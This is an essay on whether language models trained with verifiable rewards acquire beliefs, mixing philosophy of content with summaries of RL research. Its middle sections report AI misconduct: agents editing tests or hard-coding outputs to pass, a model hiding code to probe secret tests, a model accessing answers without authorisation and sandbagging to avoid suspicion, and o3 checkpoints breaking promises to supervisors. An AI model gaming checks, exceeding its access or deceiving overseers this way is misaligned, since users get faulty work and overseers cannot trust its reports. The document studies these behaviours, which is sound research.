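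Nanay restricts the theory to simple states that directly guide action, and requires only that being correct makes success more probable. González de Prado Salas replies with the example of a frog that aims its tongue at a fly. If the frog is in the Northern Hemisphere, the fly's being there also makes success more probable. If we instead choose the condition that raises the probability most, it will include the absence of wind gusts and falling leaves, which the frog presumably doesn't represent.

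### One reward for many states

These difficulties return in RLVR, where one reward may cover thousands of tokens and all the states that produced them. Training also adds other obstacles. Kim and Yun, for example, allowed Lean 15 seconds for each proof, so a step could contribute to a reward only if it was valid and Lean finished in time. Every problem in the run had the same time limit, so comparing problems would not remove this condition.

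Varied problems can still do much to separate one state from the others. A state that represents how many pieces a line contains might help a model correct an average in one problem, predict a program's output in another and set the width of a table in a third. The other states would differ each time. If attempts that use the count correctly pass more often across all these problems, the combined updates favour the state for its contribution to each one. This is roughly Nanay's system of equations, solved by averaging. A model trained only to give short answers to one kind of question is closer to González de Prado Salas's young children and animals.

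Checking single steps reduces the problem further. Lean accepts or rejects a tactic based on the proof up to that point, not on what the model writes afterwards.

GRPO may also answer the objection about shared obstacles, at least on the historical reading. If the computer that runs the tests breaks down, every attempt in a group fails, so the rewards change nothing. Training needs a working computer to strengthen any state, but that doesn't explain why it strengthened one state rather than another. This seems a good reason to leave the working computer out of the state's content, and it comes from the training rule, not from anyone's interests.

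Comparing attempts doesn't remove every unwanted condition. Some valid proofs in a group may finish within 15 seconds while others don't, so training can favour states that make proofs quick as well as states that make them valid. Two states that always occur together in training will also receive the same credit, whichever caused the success. The comparison also does little for the dispositional reading, because on that reading it doesn't matter why training favoured a state.

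## When passing the check and being right come apart

Checks usually pass correct work and fail faulty work, so training reinforces a state that leads to correct work about as much as one that merely leads to passes. Suppose a model is repairing the function that averages a line of numbers. It enters a state that makes it stop editing and submit, and it earns a reward because the tests pass. The state might represent that the function is now correct, or only that the function will pass. Since training reinforced the state whenever the tests passed, success semantics seems to favour "this will pass". If all of a model's states had contents of that kind, the model would have beliefs about its tests but none about its code.

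### The frog's food and the model's tests

Philosophers illustrate this problem with a frog that snaps at small dark moving things. Its detector might represent flies, food, or just small dark moving things, and in the frog's usual surroundings the same objects fit all three descriptions. On the historical reading, the detector represents food, because that is the property of the targets that explains why frogs kept the habit.

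The test is necessary because a property can become more common without having helped. In 1984 the philosopher Elliott Sober illustrated this with a toy that lets balls drop through holes. The smallest balls reach the bottom, and they all happen to be green, but they get there because of their size. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) produces the same effect in a very simple policy trained by GRPO. The reward depended on a hidden quality of each action, and the experimenters added a trait that was correlated with this quality but did not affect the reward. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative. So if a state that tracks correctness becomes stronger during RLVR, the tracking may have played no part in strengthening it.

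We can apply the test to the averaging function by looking at cases where passing and correctness differ. A correct function gets no reward if a misprint in the tests makes it fail, while a function that returns 20 for the tested line and nonsense for every other line gets the full reward. In both cases, whether the function passed explains what training reinforced, and whether it was correct does not.

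The reasoning that supports "this will pass" would give the wrong result for the frog. Snapping at food became common because frogs that did it left more offspring, and a meal did not help spread the habit if the frog died before it could reproduce. If a state represented whatever came last before selection, the frog's detector would represent the prospect of offspring, and so would every other state that natural selection has shaped. Passing the check has the same place in RLVR, because every reinforced state led to a pass, whether it concerned a comma, a file name or a calendar entry. If these states all represented "this will pass", their contents could not explain why one changes how the model counts the numbers and another changes how it adds them up.

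A better use of the test is to ask how each state led to a pass. Representing that the line had split into four pieces helped because there were four pieces, and a misprint in some other test would not change that. The rival content is therefore mainly a problem for states about finished work, such as the one that makes the model submit. For those states, the best explanation of the passes depends on how thorough the tests are. If hardly any faulty function gets through, correctness explains the passes. If the tests cover only two inputs, the functions that pass have nothing in common except the right results for those two, so getting those results is a better explanation than correctness, just as "food" is better than "fly" if frogs also did well on beetles.

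Williams discusses a related test for internal structures that resemble something outside the system, such as the cells in a rat's brain that act as a map of its surroundings. The map represents the surroundings only if the rat's success in finding its way depends on how closely the two match. Williams warns that a structure may match one thing merely because that thing resembles another, and that the match with the other thing explains the performance. For the coding model, one could alter the internal state that leads it to submit so that the state tracked correctness less closely but test results just as closely. If the model passed as often as before, its success did not depend on the match with correctness.

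### Passing without being right

In reward hacking, a model earns reward by passing a check without doing what the check was meant to test. *ImpossibleBench* (Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini, 2025) measures how readily coding agents do this. It takes tasks from existing benchmarks and alters the tests to contradict the written instructions. For example, if the instructions ask for an average, an altered test might require a different number. No solution that follows the instructions can pass, so the pass rate measures how often agents cheat. On one set of tasks, adapted from real software repairs, GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the time. Agents edited the tests, or wrote code that recognised the test inputs and returned the outputs needed to pass.

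A high rate does not show that the model preferred passing to doing what the user wanted. Programmers often treat tests as the more exact statement of a task, and an agent might do the same when tests and instructions conflict. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes several later cases that are harder to explain this way. METR, which evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to extract information about a secret set of tests. One of Anthropic's Claude Mythos models gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

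The Mythos model had the right answers and chose to submit something else, so it seems to have distinguished between what was right and what would satisfy a checker. This behaviour is hard to explain if the model's states represented only what would pass. Hacking of this kind is poor evidence that reward has replaced beliefs about the task with beliefs about the check, because the model needs both kinds of belief to do it.

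Models can also earn rewards through simpler shortcuts. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* describes training models on two puzzles, scheduling activities and finding the longest increasing subsequence in a list of numbers. Each problem had exactly one best solution, which a program could verify, so the models had no faulty check to exploit. RLVR improved the scores, but often by reinforcing superficial heuristics. A state behind such a heuristic may represent a surface feature of the problem that usually accompanies the right answer, rather than correctness or passing the check.

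The check itself can also deteriorate if it is part of the model. Dash and colleagues had a model judge its own responses against a checklist. The model could then raise its reward by writing better responses or by becoming a more lenient judge, and it became more lenient. Its reward rose, but its accuracy on a separate rule-based test of following instructions fell from 73.9 to 55.1 per cent within 400 steps. In this kind of collapse, the model answers "yes" to almost every checklist item, so a "yes" no longer indicates whether the response meets the item. Dash and colleagues counteracted this by also training the model on items with known verdicts and by penalising it for approving everything. If the check is a separate program, a model can learn to exploit gaps in it, but training the model does not make the check more lenient.

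### Teaching a model what its grader rewards

A model that aims to do what users want and one that aims for high scores from its automated grader behave identically wherever the grader rewards what users want. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues, of Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed models' beliefs about the grader and observed whether the models' behaviour changed too. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour changes. In their summary for OpenAI, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), they add that reward-seeking and reward hacking do not imply each other. A model might skip difficult tests out of habit without representing a grader, and a reward-seeker might behave well because it expects good behaviour to earn reward.

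Their first experiments used neutral questions of coding style. In Python, for example, a programmer can build a list with a compact expression called a comprehension or with a longer loop. The researchers had a language model write thousands of articles, memos and other documents set in a fictional world. In these documents, the graders used in RLVR reward comprehensions while users prefer loops. They trained one copy of the model on these documents with the ordinary next-token loss, and trained another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. Then they gave both copies coding tasks and calculated

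gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them) − (rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers loops)

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preferences over the users'. The documents had to give the grader and the users conflicting preferences because a model that learned only the grader's might assume that users shared them. The documents described only what people and graders prefer, not how AI models respond, so the model could not learn its behaviour by imitation. The researchers kept the preferences out of the prompt because a model might disbelieve them there or suspect a test.

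The team applied the method to four checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training) from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. For each checkpoint, they trained 36 copies to cover three questions of style and every pairing of four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoints, whichever authority opposed it. The gaps between the other authorities changed much less, so the model had not simply become more responsive to documents about anyone's preferences. The growth was clear on short Python tasks but mixed on two of the four evaluations the team examined most closely.

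Another experiment involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although it could complete its task only by using it. One copy had learned that the grader rewards completing tasks at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The model broke its promise at these rates:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
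|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference between the two beliefs rose from 16 to 78 percentage points. A test in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator showed a similar pattern. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty in general. Comparing the two copies is therefore more informative than any single rate.

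To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified whom or what each version was trained to please. It failed for the user-pleasing version on three of four evaluations, where that version still slightly favoured the grader. They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack. In one, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points, compared with 33 in the unmodified model. In the other, which had learned reward hacking less thoroughly, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15.

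These results are relevant to belief because the documents contained nothing about what the model should do. Abel and Ho suggest that combining goals with new knowledge is perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour. A runner who wants to avoid injury and learns that stretching prevents it starts stretching without anyone telling her to. The late o3 checkpoint seems to work this way. It breaks its promise if it has learned that the grader rewards completion and usually keeps it if it has learned the opposite, as we would expect if it wanted the grader's approval. On Whyte's principle, the state behind the broken promise would represent that the grader rewards completion, since that is when breaking the promise would fulfil the desire for approval.

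The historical reading has more difficulty with this state, because the model acquired it through the next-token loss, from documents about a fictional world, and no reward had depended on it. Read strictly, the account implies that the state's function would concern only the text of the documents, like the states of a student model trained on a teacher's transcripts. A defender could reply that earlier rewards had strengthened the model's general way of using information about graders, and that new information of this kind inherits its function from there. On either view, the model in this experiment got the information from text and apparently got much of its tendency to act on it from reinforcement learning.

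The experiment also changes the problem of rival contents. In one transcript, which the researchers selected as a striking example, the late checkpoint recalls that OpenAI's leadership treats any broken commitment as a serious failure. It considers honestly reporting that it can't finish, then reasons about what its grader would accept and breaks the promise. This model represents both what its developers want and what the grader rewards. Its reasoning treats passing as something to achieve, so passing is more plausibly the content of the model's goal than of all its beliefs.

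There are also competing accounts of what the model's goal is. A contributor to the discussion of *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* thinks that o3 wants to "solve the task" in certain coding contexts, and doubts that it would tamper with its reward mechanism if it could. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is one of several motivations that training would favour about equally. For example, a model might value a high score for its own sake, or as a way to keep training from changing it. Højmark and colleagues' measure does not distinguish between these two motivations, because both make behaviour depend on beliefs about the grader.

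It is also uncertain how widely the result applies. The blogger vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after RLVR, and found no such effect. This suggests that RLVR doesn't automatically produce reward-seeking, though the o3 run presumably used much more reinforcement learning, and perhaps more varied tasks.

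### Varied training

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues offer a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Physics of RL* proposes one candidate, hypothesizing that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

If developers spread 10,000 updates evenly over 100 environments, a trick that works in only one environment can be reinforced by at most 100 updates, while a strategy that works everywhere can be reinforced by all 10,000. With a single environment, all 10,000 updates could reinforce either one, and the trick would probably come to dominate if the model tried it more often at the start. Similarly, in the toy model in *Physics of RL*, reasoning about reward comes to dominate if training is diverse enough, even when such reasoning is very rare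 at first. The rarer it is at first, the more diverse training has to be.

Variety also helps training credit each state for its own contribution to success, whichever goal the model ends up with. Working out the facts helps in almost every environment. Even a model whose only goal is to please its grader has to work out how many pieces a line contains and which hours are free on Friday, at least where the check is hard to fool.

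Training a model in varied environments cannot by itself favour seeking reward over doing the task, because both are general strategies and both pass wherever the checks are accurate. Seeking reward has an advantage only where the check accepts faulty work or rejects good work. Developers who add many new environments with weak checks would therefore strengthen both the model's knowledge and its incentive to pass the check rather than do the task.

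### Guessing and stated confidence

A right-or-wrong reward creates another gap between success and belief, even when the check never makes a mistake. If a model has a chance p of being right, a guess scores p on average and "I don't know" scores zero, so guessing scores higher whenever p is above zero. Adam Kalai and colleagues make this argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) and conclude that tests that give no credit for admitting uncertainty encourage models to state falsehoods confidently.

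GRPO turns this incentive into updates to the model. Suppose a model's guesses on some question are right 30 per cent of the time, and in a large group of attempts it guesses half the time and says "I don't know" the other half. The mean reward is 0.15 and the standard deviation is about 0.36. Each right guess gets an advantage of about +2.38, while each wrong guess and each "I don't know" gets about −0.42. Guessing therefore has an average advantage of about +0.42, so the model learns to guess more often. In practice, RLVR tends to make models abstain less and express more confidence.

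This matters for success semantics because Dokic and Engel restrict Whyte's principle to full beliefs. A model that assigns Warsaw a slightly higher probability than Kraków of being the answer will output "Warsaw" and earn the same reward as a model that is certain. We can't tell from the answer's success which model had a full belief, and the reward doesn't encourage the uncertain model to express its uncertainty.

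In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Mehul Damani and colleagues tried a reward that does. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and its reward is

R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is small when the model is confident and right, or doubtful and wrong. For a model with a 30 per cent chance of being right, the possible rewards are:

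| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −0.40 |

The average reward is p² − (q − p)², which is highest when the stated confidence q equals the true chance p. Claiming certainty now earns the model less than saying nothing. Guessing still earns slightly more than silence, since 0.09 is more than 0, but only if the model presents it as a guess. To make silence the better choice, developers could deduct a point for each wrong answer, so that a plain guess with a 30 per cent chance of being right would earn −0.4 on average. Damani and colleagues found that their reward made stated confidence much more accurate without reducing the number of right answers, whereas ordinary RLVR made stated confidence less accurate.

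This reward makes the model's output reflect how confident it is in an answer, which a right-or-wrong reward does not. But it doesn't settle whether the model is confident of being right or of passing the check. Suppose a model knows for certain that its answers are correct, but one in ten entries in the answer key is wrong. Stating a confidence of 1 earns 0.80 on average, and stating 0.9 earns 0.81. Over a long run, training would push its stated confidence towards the chance of matching the key.

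### Whether a misfire presupposes content

Someone who thinks that reward-trained models have beliefs might argue that these failures support their view. If a model submits a faulty function that happens to pass, something has gone wrong, and only a state with a truth condition can be wrong. Anyone who cites such failures against the model would then have already granted that its states have content.

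The argument does not cover more elaborate kinds of reward hacking, such as secretly rewriting a test. A model that does this need not be mistaken about anything, and may know that its code is faulty. Its plan works because it is right about the code and the test, so its success, rather than a misfire, suggests that it has beliefs.

The argument assumes what it needs to show about an honest attempt that passes by luck. We can't call such an attempt the model's error until we have decided what the state that led it to submit the function represents. If the state represents that the function is correct, the state was false. If it represents that the function will pass the tests, it was true, and there was a misfire only from the developers' point of view, because they wrote the tests to detect correct code and the tests passed incorrect code.

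In the frog's case, there is another argument against the less demanding content. If the detector represented anything small, dark and moving, snapping at a pellet would not be a mistake, and hardly any other snap would be either. A content that leaves almost no room for error is suspect. This argument doesn't apply to "this will pass", which can easily be false because models often submit work that fails. "This is correct" can also be false, but in different cases. When a correct function fails a misprinted test, "this is correct" is true and "this will pass" is false. When an incorrect function passes by luck, the reverse is true.

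A test of the model's present dispositions could show whether the state that makes it ready to submit represents correctness or only a pass, without assuming that anything has misfired. Suppose all the tests have passed, and the model then receives evidence that the function gives the wrong average for a line that no test covers. If the state represented correctness, this evidence should remove it, and the model should go back to editing even though editing can't improve its test results. If the state represented only a pass, the evidence doesn't count against it, and the model should submit the function as it is.

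## How much the reward stage changes a pretrained model

A reward-trained model gained most of its knowledge during pretraining. If the reward stage changes the model very little, we may doubt that it could turn a text predictor into something with beliefs. Researchers have measured how much information rewards supply, how many parameters change, how many output tokens differ, and which problems a model can solve only after reward training.

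### The information in a reward

A pass-or-fail reward supplies at most one bit of information, which is the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a model passes with probability p, one result supplies on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

*Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) uses this formula to show that results are most informative when a model passes half the time. At a pass rate of 25 per cent, as in the eight attempts at 16/64, each result gives about 0.81 bits, and at one pass in eight it gives about 0.54. If the model always passes or always fails, the result gives no information, because we could have predicted it.

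This limit doesn't depend on the length of the attempt. Over 10,000 tokens, 0.81 bits is less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per token. In pretraining, by contrast, the model has to predict every token, so it can learn from each one. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that GPT-4 had room to store about 3 bits for each token of its training text.

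Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* applies the limit of one bit per attempt to DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The model made 5.3 million attempts during training, so rewards for correct answers supplied at most 5.3 million bits, or about two-thirds of a megabyte. DeepSeek also rewarded the use of formatting markers, which could at most double that figure. The base model had already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even at one bit per token, pretraining supplied more than a million times as much information.

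A reward with more than two possible values can supply more than one bit. For example, a checklist of three equally weighted items has four possible scores, so it can supply up to two bits. That is still very little information compared with the length of an attempt.

A small amount of information can still have a large effect if it is relevant to the task, just as twenty yes-or-no answers can pick out one item from a million. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* that only the features of an attempt that help it pass are correlated with reward. Over many attempts, updates that favour a sound method therefore add up, while updates to incidental features, such as whether an attempt begins with "First" or "Let's see", roughly cancel out. A model that learns by imitating a worked solution has to learn the phrasing along with the method,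 because the solution doesn't show which of them matters.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post whose author calls it speculative, makes a similar argument. Pretraining supplies far more information than rewards do, but most of it has little to do with any particular task, whereas the information from rewards is all about success. On this view, rewards work well only when pretraining has already brought the model close to solving the task, and they could not teach it a language from scratch.

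### Changes to the parameters

Most of a model's parameters seem to stay unchanged during reinforcement learning. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models with their earlier versions and found that between 68.5 and 96 per cent of the parameters had not changed, including 86 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. After training on example responses with the next-token loss, only 6 to 15 per cent were unchanged.

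The parameters that changed were spread across almost every layer. When the team repeated two of the training runs and let only those parameters change, it got nearly identical models that did at least as well on the tests. But the reward may not explain why so few parameters change. Some of the models had learned from human preferences rather than checks, and the team saw the same pattern when a model trained with the next-token loss on its own filtered attempts. The team suspects the main cause is training on text close to what the model would have written anyway.

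Rounding also hides many small changes. Most of these models store each parameter in bfloat16, a format that keeps only two or three significant digits. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), a change smaller than about 1/256 of the parameter's size disappears in this format. A parameter of 0.5, for example, has to move by about 0.002 before the stored value changes. The training program keeps a more precise copy, where small changes can add up. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) notes that nearly every parameter in the precise copy can change while about 99 per cent of the rounded values sent to the running model stay the same.

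Researchers disagree about how much rounding explains why so many parameters appear unchanged. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) argues that rounding exaggerates a real tendency of reinforcement learning to leave certain parameters alone. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) finds that the share of unchanged parameters falls as training continues. The 86 per cent figure for DeepSeek-R1-Zero therefore means that most changes were too small to register, not that training had no effect on those parameters.

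Morris and colleagues deliberately limited how much training could change a model. They used rewards to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the school word problems in GSM8K, adjusting only 13 numbers. Each number controlled a fixed pattern of changes across many parameters. Accuracy rose from 76 to 91 per cent, and with 120 numbers it reached 95 per cent. When the model learned from worked solutions instead, adjusting 13 numbers raised accuracy only to 83 per cent.

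The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, as much as a phrase of 26 letters. That is far too little to describe how to solve word problems, so the model must already have had most of the method. Qwen models may be unusual here, because they may have seen similar problems in pretraining. Morris and colleagues also found that larger models needed smaller updates to get most of the benefit.

### Changes to the outputs

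At most positions in a solution, a reward-trained model and its base model prefer the same next token. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the benefit of training comes from the other positions. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, with GRPO and tested it on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. Training raised the share of correct attempts from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent.

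They then had the two models write solutions together. At each position, a program compared the two models' most probable tokens. If these matched, the base model generated the next token as usual. If they differed, the program used the trained model's token. The models disagreed at about 4 per cent of positions, and using the trained model's tokens there recovered 90.5 per cent of the gain from training (95 per cent confidence interval, 77 to 109 per cent). On MATH-500, a set of 500 easier problems, the method recovered between 86.5 and 106.6 per cent of the gain for three pairs of models, including one pair from Meta's Llama family.

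The solutions averaged about 6,200 tokens, so 4 per cent is still roughly 250 borrowed tokens in each. Each borrowed token also becomes part of the text that the base model continues. These solutions were almost twice as long as the base model's own, although the base model generated 96 per cent of their tokens.

All these solutions began with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word. Zhang and colleagues started the base model's answers with "Alright" and let it write the rest. This recovered 35 per cent of the gain. The word contains no mathematics, so it presumably prompted a way of working that the base model had already learned.

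| How the solution was written | Correct attempts | Share of gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.0% | 0% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| The same, with the base model's favourite token wherever the models disagreed | 14.7% | 51% |
| Base model, with the trained model's token wherever the models disagreed | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| Trained model alone | 19.3% | 100% |

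The later tokens taken from the trained model added 5.2 percentage points beyond the gain from the opening word. Replacing them with the base model's most probable tokens gave less than a third of that benefit, so most of it came from which tokens the trained model selected, not just from selecting more decisively.

Those choices are hard to reduce to a rule. The trained model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per solution, compared with about 0.3 times for the base model, but a rule that made the base model write "Wait" at certain points cut its accuracy to 4.5 per cent. In a sample of 38 successful solutions to problems that the base model had never solved, about three-quarters of the borrowed tokens made ordinary changes of wording rather than adding words like "Wait".

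A badly placed "Wait" can interrupt reasoning that was going well. In one successful solution, the trained model wrote "Wait" just after reaching a total of 809, then checked for double-counting. Zhang and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may improve a model's ability to detect when its reasoning has gone wrong. If so, the state behind "wait" resembles the chicken's avoidance more than a habit of using the word. But they tested only fixed rules, so a more sophisticated rule might work without any such ability.

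### Old skills and new ones

Changing a few tokens could still let a model solve problems that were previously beyond it. Researchers usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p, its chance of doing so at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem 1 per cent of the time has a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

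Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reward-based training on mathematics, code and problems with images. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version within 128 attempts.

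The base model's correct answers don't seem to be lucky guesses. The researchers read the reasoning behind its correct answers to 25 of the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. The base model also assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions. They concluded that current RLVR mostly makes models more likely to produce solutions they could already produce.

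Training can raise the average score while reducing the range of problems a model can solve. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 1 per cent of the time, and training raises the first to 60 per cent but lowers the second to zero. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 1 to 30 per cent, but pass@256 falls from 92 to 50 per cent.

This loss of variety may be avoidable. Within 256 attempts, Zhang and colleagues' trained model solved 61.4 per cent of the AIME problems and the base model 61.6 per cent, while the two models writing together solved 67.5 per cent. The pair's advantage over the base model could be due to chance, but the result suggests that the trained model's choices can help without reducing variety.

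Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, argue that RLVR can produce new abilities by making existing skills more reliable. They invented calculation tasks unlikely to appear in any pretraining text. In one, the model combines the settings of a machine with three lettered wheels by adding the positions of the letters and starting again at A after Z. They trained models only on single calculations, then tested them on chains of two to five. Of the problems the models had failed in all 128 attempts before training, 22.6 per cent became solvable at least one time in eight. The average success rate on these newly solvable problems was about 60 per cent.

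This can happen because the chances of getting each step right multiply. A model that gets each step right 30 per cent of the time completes five steps about 0.24 per cent of the time (0.3⁵). If training raises the figure for each step to 70 per cent, the model completes all five about 17 per cent of the time. The trained models, especially those from the Llama and Gemma families, also lost some single-step skills.

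Part of the dispute is about how many attempts to allow. A model with a 0.24 per cent chance of solving a problem would probably fail in 128 attempts, but it would have about a 91 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000. Yue and colleagues could therefore say that the solution was already there. But if a base model gets each step of a twenty-step task right 30 per cent of the time, its chance of completing the task is about three or four in 100 billion, compared with about 12 per cent at a 90 per cent success rate per step. Nobody could find the base model's solution by sampling. Yue and colleagues note that, with enough attempts, even random tokens would form a correct solution. For long tasks, then, we learn very little by calling an ability "already present" because some number of attempts would reveal it.

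Other studies report wider abilities after training. Mingjie Liu and colleagues argued in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged reinforcement learning lets models solve a wider range of problems, and Lifan Yuan and colleagues argued the same year that models learn new skills by combining old ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that raised pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. A teacher first guided the models on problems at or beyond the edge of their abilities, and reinforcement learning then consolidated what they had learned. Some of the new ability may therefore have come from the teacher, as in distillation. Yue and colleagues found that distillation can widen the range of problems a model solves.

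### Random rewards

A model can improve during reward-based training even when the rewards don't depend on its answers. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers. Rewarding only certain wrong answers raised it by 24.1 points.

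The result depended heavily on the model. Several kinds of faulty reward also helped the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, but they rarely helped Llama 3 or OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and sometimes made them worse. The two OLMo 2 models tested improved substantially only with correct rewards. The test problems also mattered. On the 2025 AIME, which was written after the models' training data ended, correct rewards clearly outperformed faulty ones even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

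Shao and colleagues suspect that GRPO's cap on changes in probability favours whatever a model already tends to do, even when the rewards are random. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons by writing Python code, although it can't run the code. Its answers were right 60.9 per cent of the time with code and 28.0 per cent without it. After training with faulty rewards, the share of answers containing code rose from 65 per cent to about 90 per cent or more.

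*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, describes two rival explanations and concludes that the question is still open. The first is that the model had memorised the test. Given the first 60 per cent of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest in 54.6 per cent of cases, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) therefore proposes that faulty rewards make the model recall stored answers. The second is that random rewards do less damage to a stronger model, because fewer of the attempts they reinforce by chance are wrong.

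Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, show that neither memory nor the quality of the attempts can be the whole explanation. They used newly generated arithmetic problems and two checkpoints of OLMo 2, one from the end of pretraining and one after 5 billion more tokens of mid-training, an extra stage of next-token prediction on selected text. Both checkpoints trained on the same attempts with the same random rewards. When the later checkpoint had written the attempts, it gained 13.7 percentage points on average, while the earlier one gained 2.9. Individual runs varied widely, and the best took the later checkpoint from 13.5 to 80 per cent.

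In another test, the researchers replaced the arithmetic problems with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. With random rewards, the best run still raised a mid-trained checkpoint's accuracy on real problems from 20.5 to 68.5 per cent. Without the instruction, its accuracy hardly changed. Although training included no solvable problems, it seems to have made the model's existing abilities easier to use.

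Better performance is difficult to use as evidence on the historical reading, because random rewards can also improve performance but cannot strengthen a state for leading to success. To show that success did the strengthening, researchers need to compare correct rewards with random ones. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, correct rewards produced a gain only 7.7 points larger than random rewards did. The evidence is much stronger for the two OLMo 2 models in Shao and colleagues' tests, because they made large gains only when the rewards were correct.

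### Small open models and frontier models

Most of these measurements come from small models and short training runs. Zhang and colleagues' main model had 4 billion parameters, and the largest base model that Yue and colleagues tested had 32 billion. Wang and colleagues trained their models for 100 steps, and Shao and colleagues for 300. By comparison, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had 671 billion parameters and trained for 10,400 steps. Shao and colleagues limited their conclusion about existing abilities to the amounts of compute typical of open-source training. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would let reward-trained models overtake their base models at large k.

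The share of computing used for reward-based training varies widely. The DeepSeek-R1-Zero run used about 101,000 processor-hours, roughly 4 per cent of the 2.66 million that DeepSeek reported for pretraining the base model. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it said it had run reinforcement learning at the scale of pretraining. We can't infer the share for the newest models from either example, because frontier developers publish little about these runs. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that they don't usually disclose even the number of tokens in an attempt.

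The reward stage could use a large share of the computing in training and still supply a small share of the information, because much of that computing goes into generating attempts that each earn a single reward. But longer runs on more varied tasks give training more chances to change a model. In Højmark and colleagues' experiments, o3's tendency to follow its grader grew during a run. We should therefore be cautious about treating the results for small models as limits on what reward-based training can do.

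AI models have since solved famous open problems in mathematics, so finished systems can do far more than repeat known solutions. But these systems go through several stages of training and may also use a lot of computation while working on a problem. A proof alone does not show which of these was responsible.

### From a small change to an unchanged mind

The measurements can be used to argue against giving reward-based training a large role in belief. Rewards supply little information, noticeably change only some of a base model's parameters, and alter about one token in 25. Most of the solutions they encourage are ones the model could already produce. According to this argument, if the base model has no beliefs, a change this small could not give it any.

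However, a small change can be important. Ramsey's chicken may learn only whether a caterpillar made it ill from a single bad meal, which is about one bit of information. It can already see caterpillars and tell them apart from seeds. The illness only leads it to avoid caterpillars when it sees them, but Ramsey counts that avoidance as the belief that they are poisonous.

Something similar could happen in a model repairing the function that averages a line of numbers. Suppose the base model has a state that tracks how many pieces the line contains, and uses it to predict the program's output but not to decide how to edit the program. A small parameter change could let the same state guide the edits. On the dispositional reading, the state's content would then depend partly on when those edits succeed.

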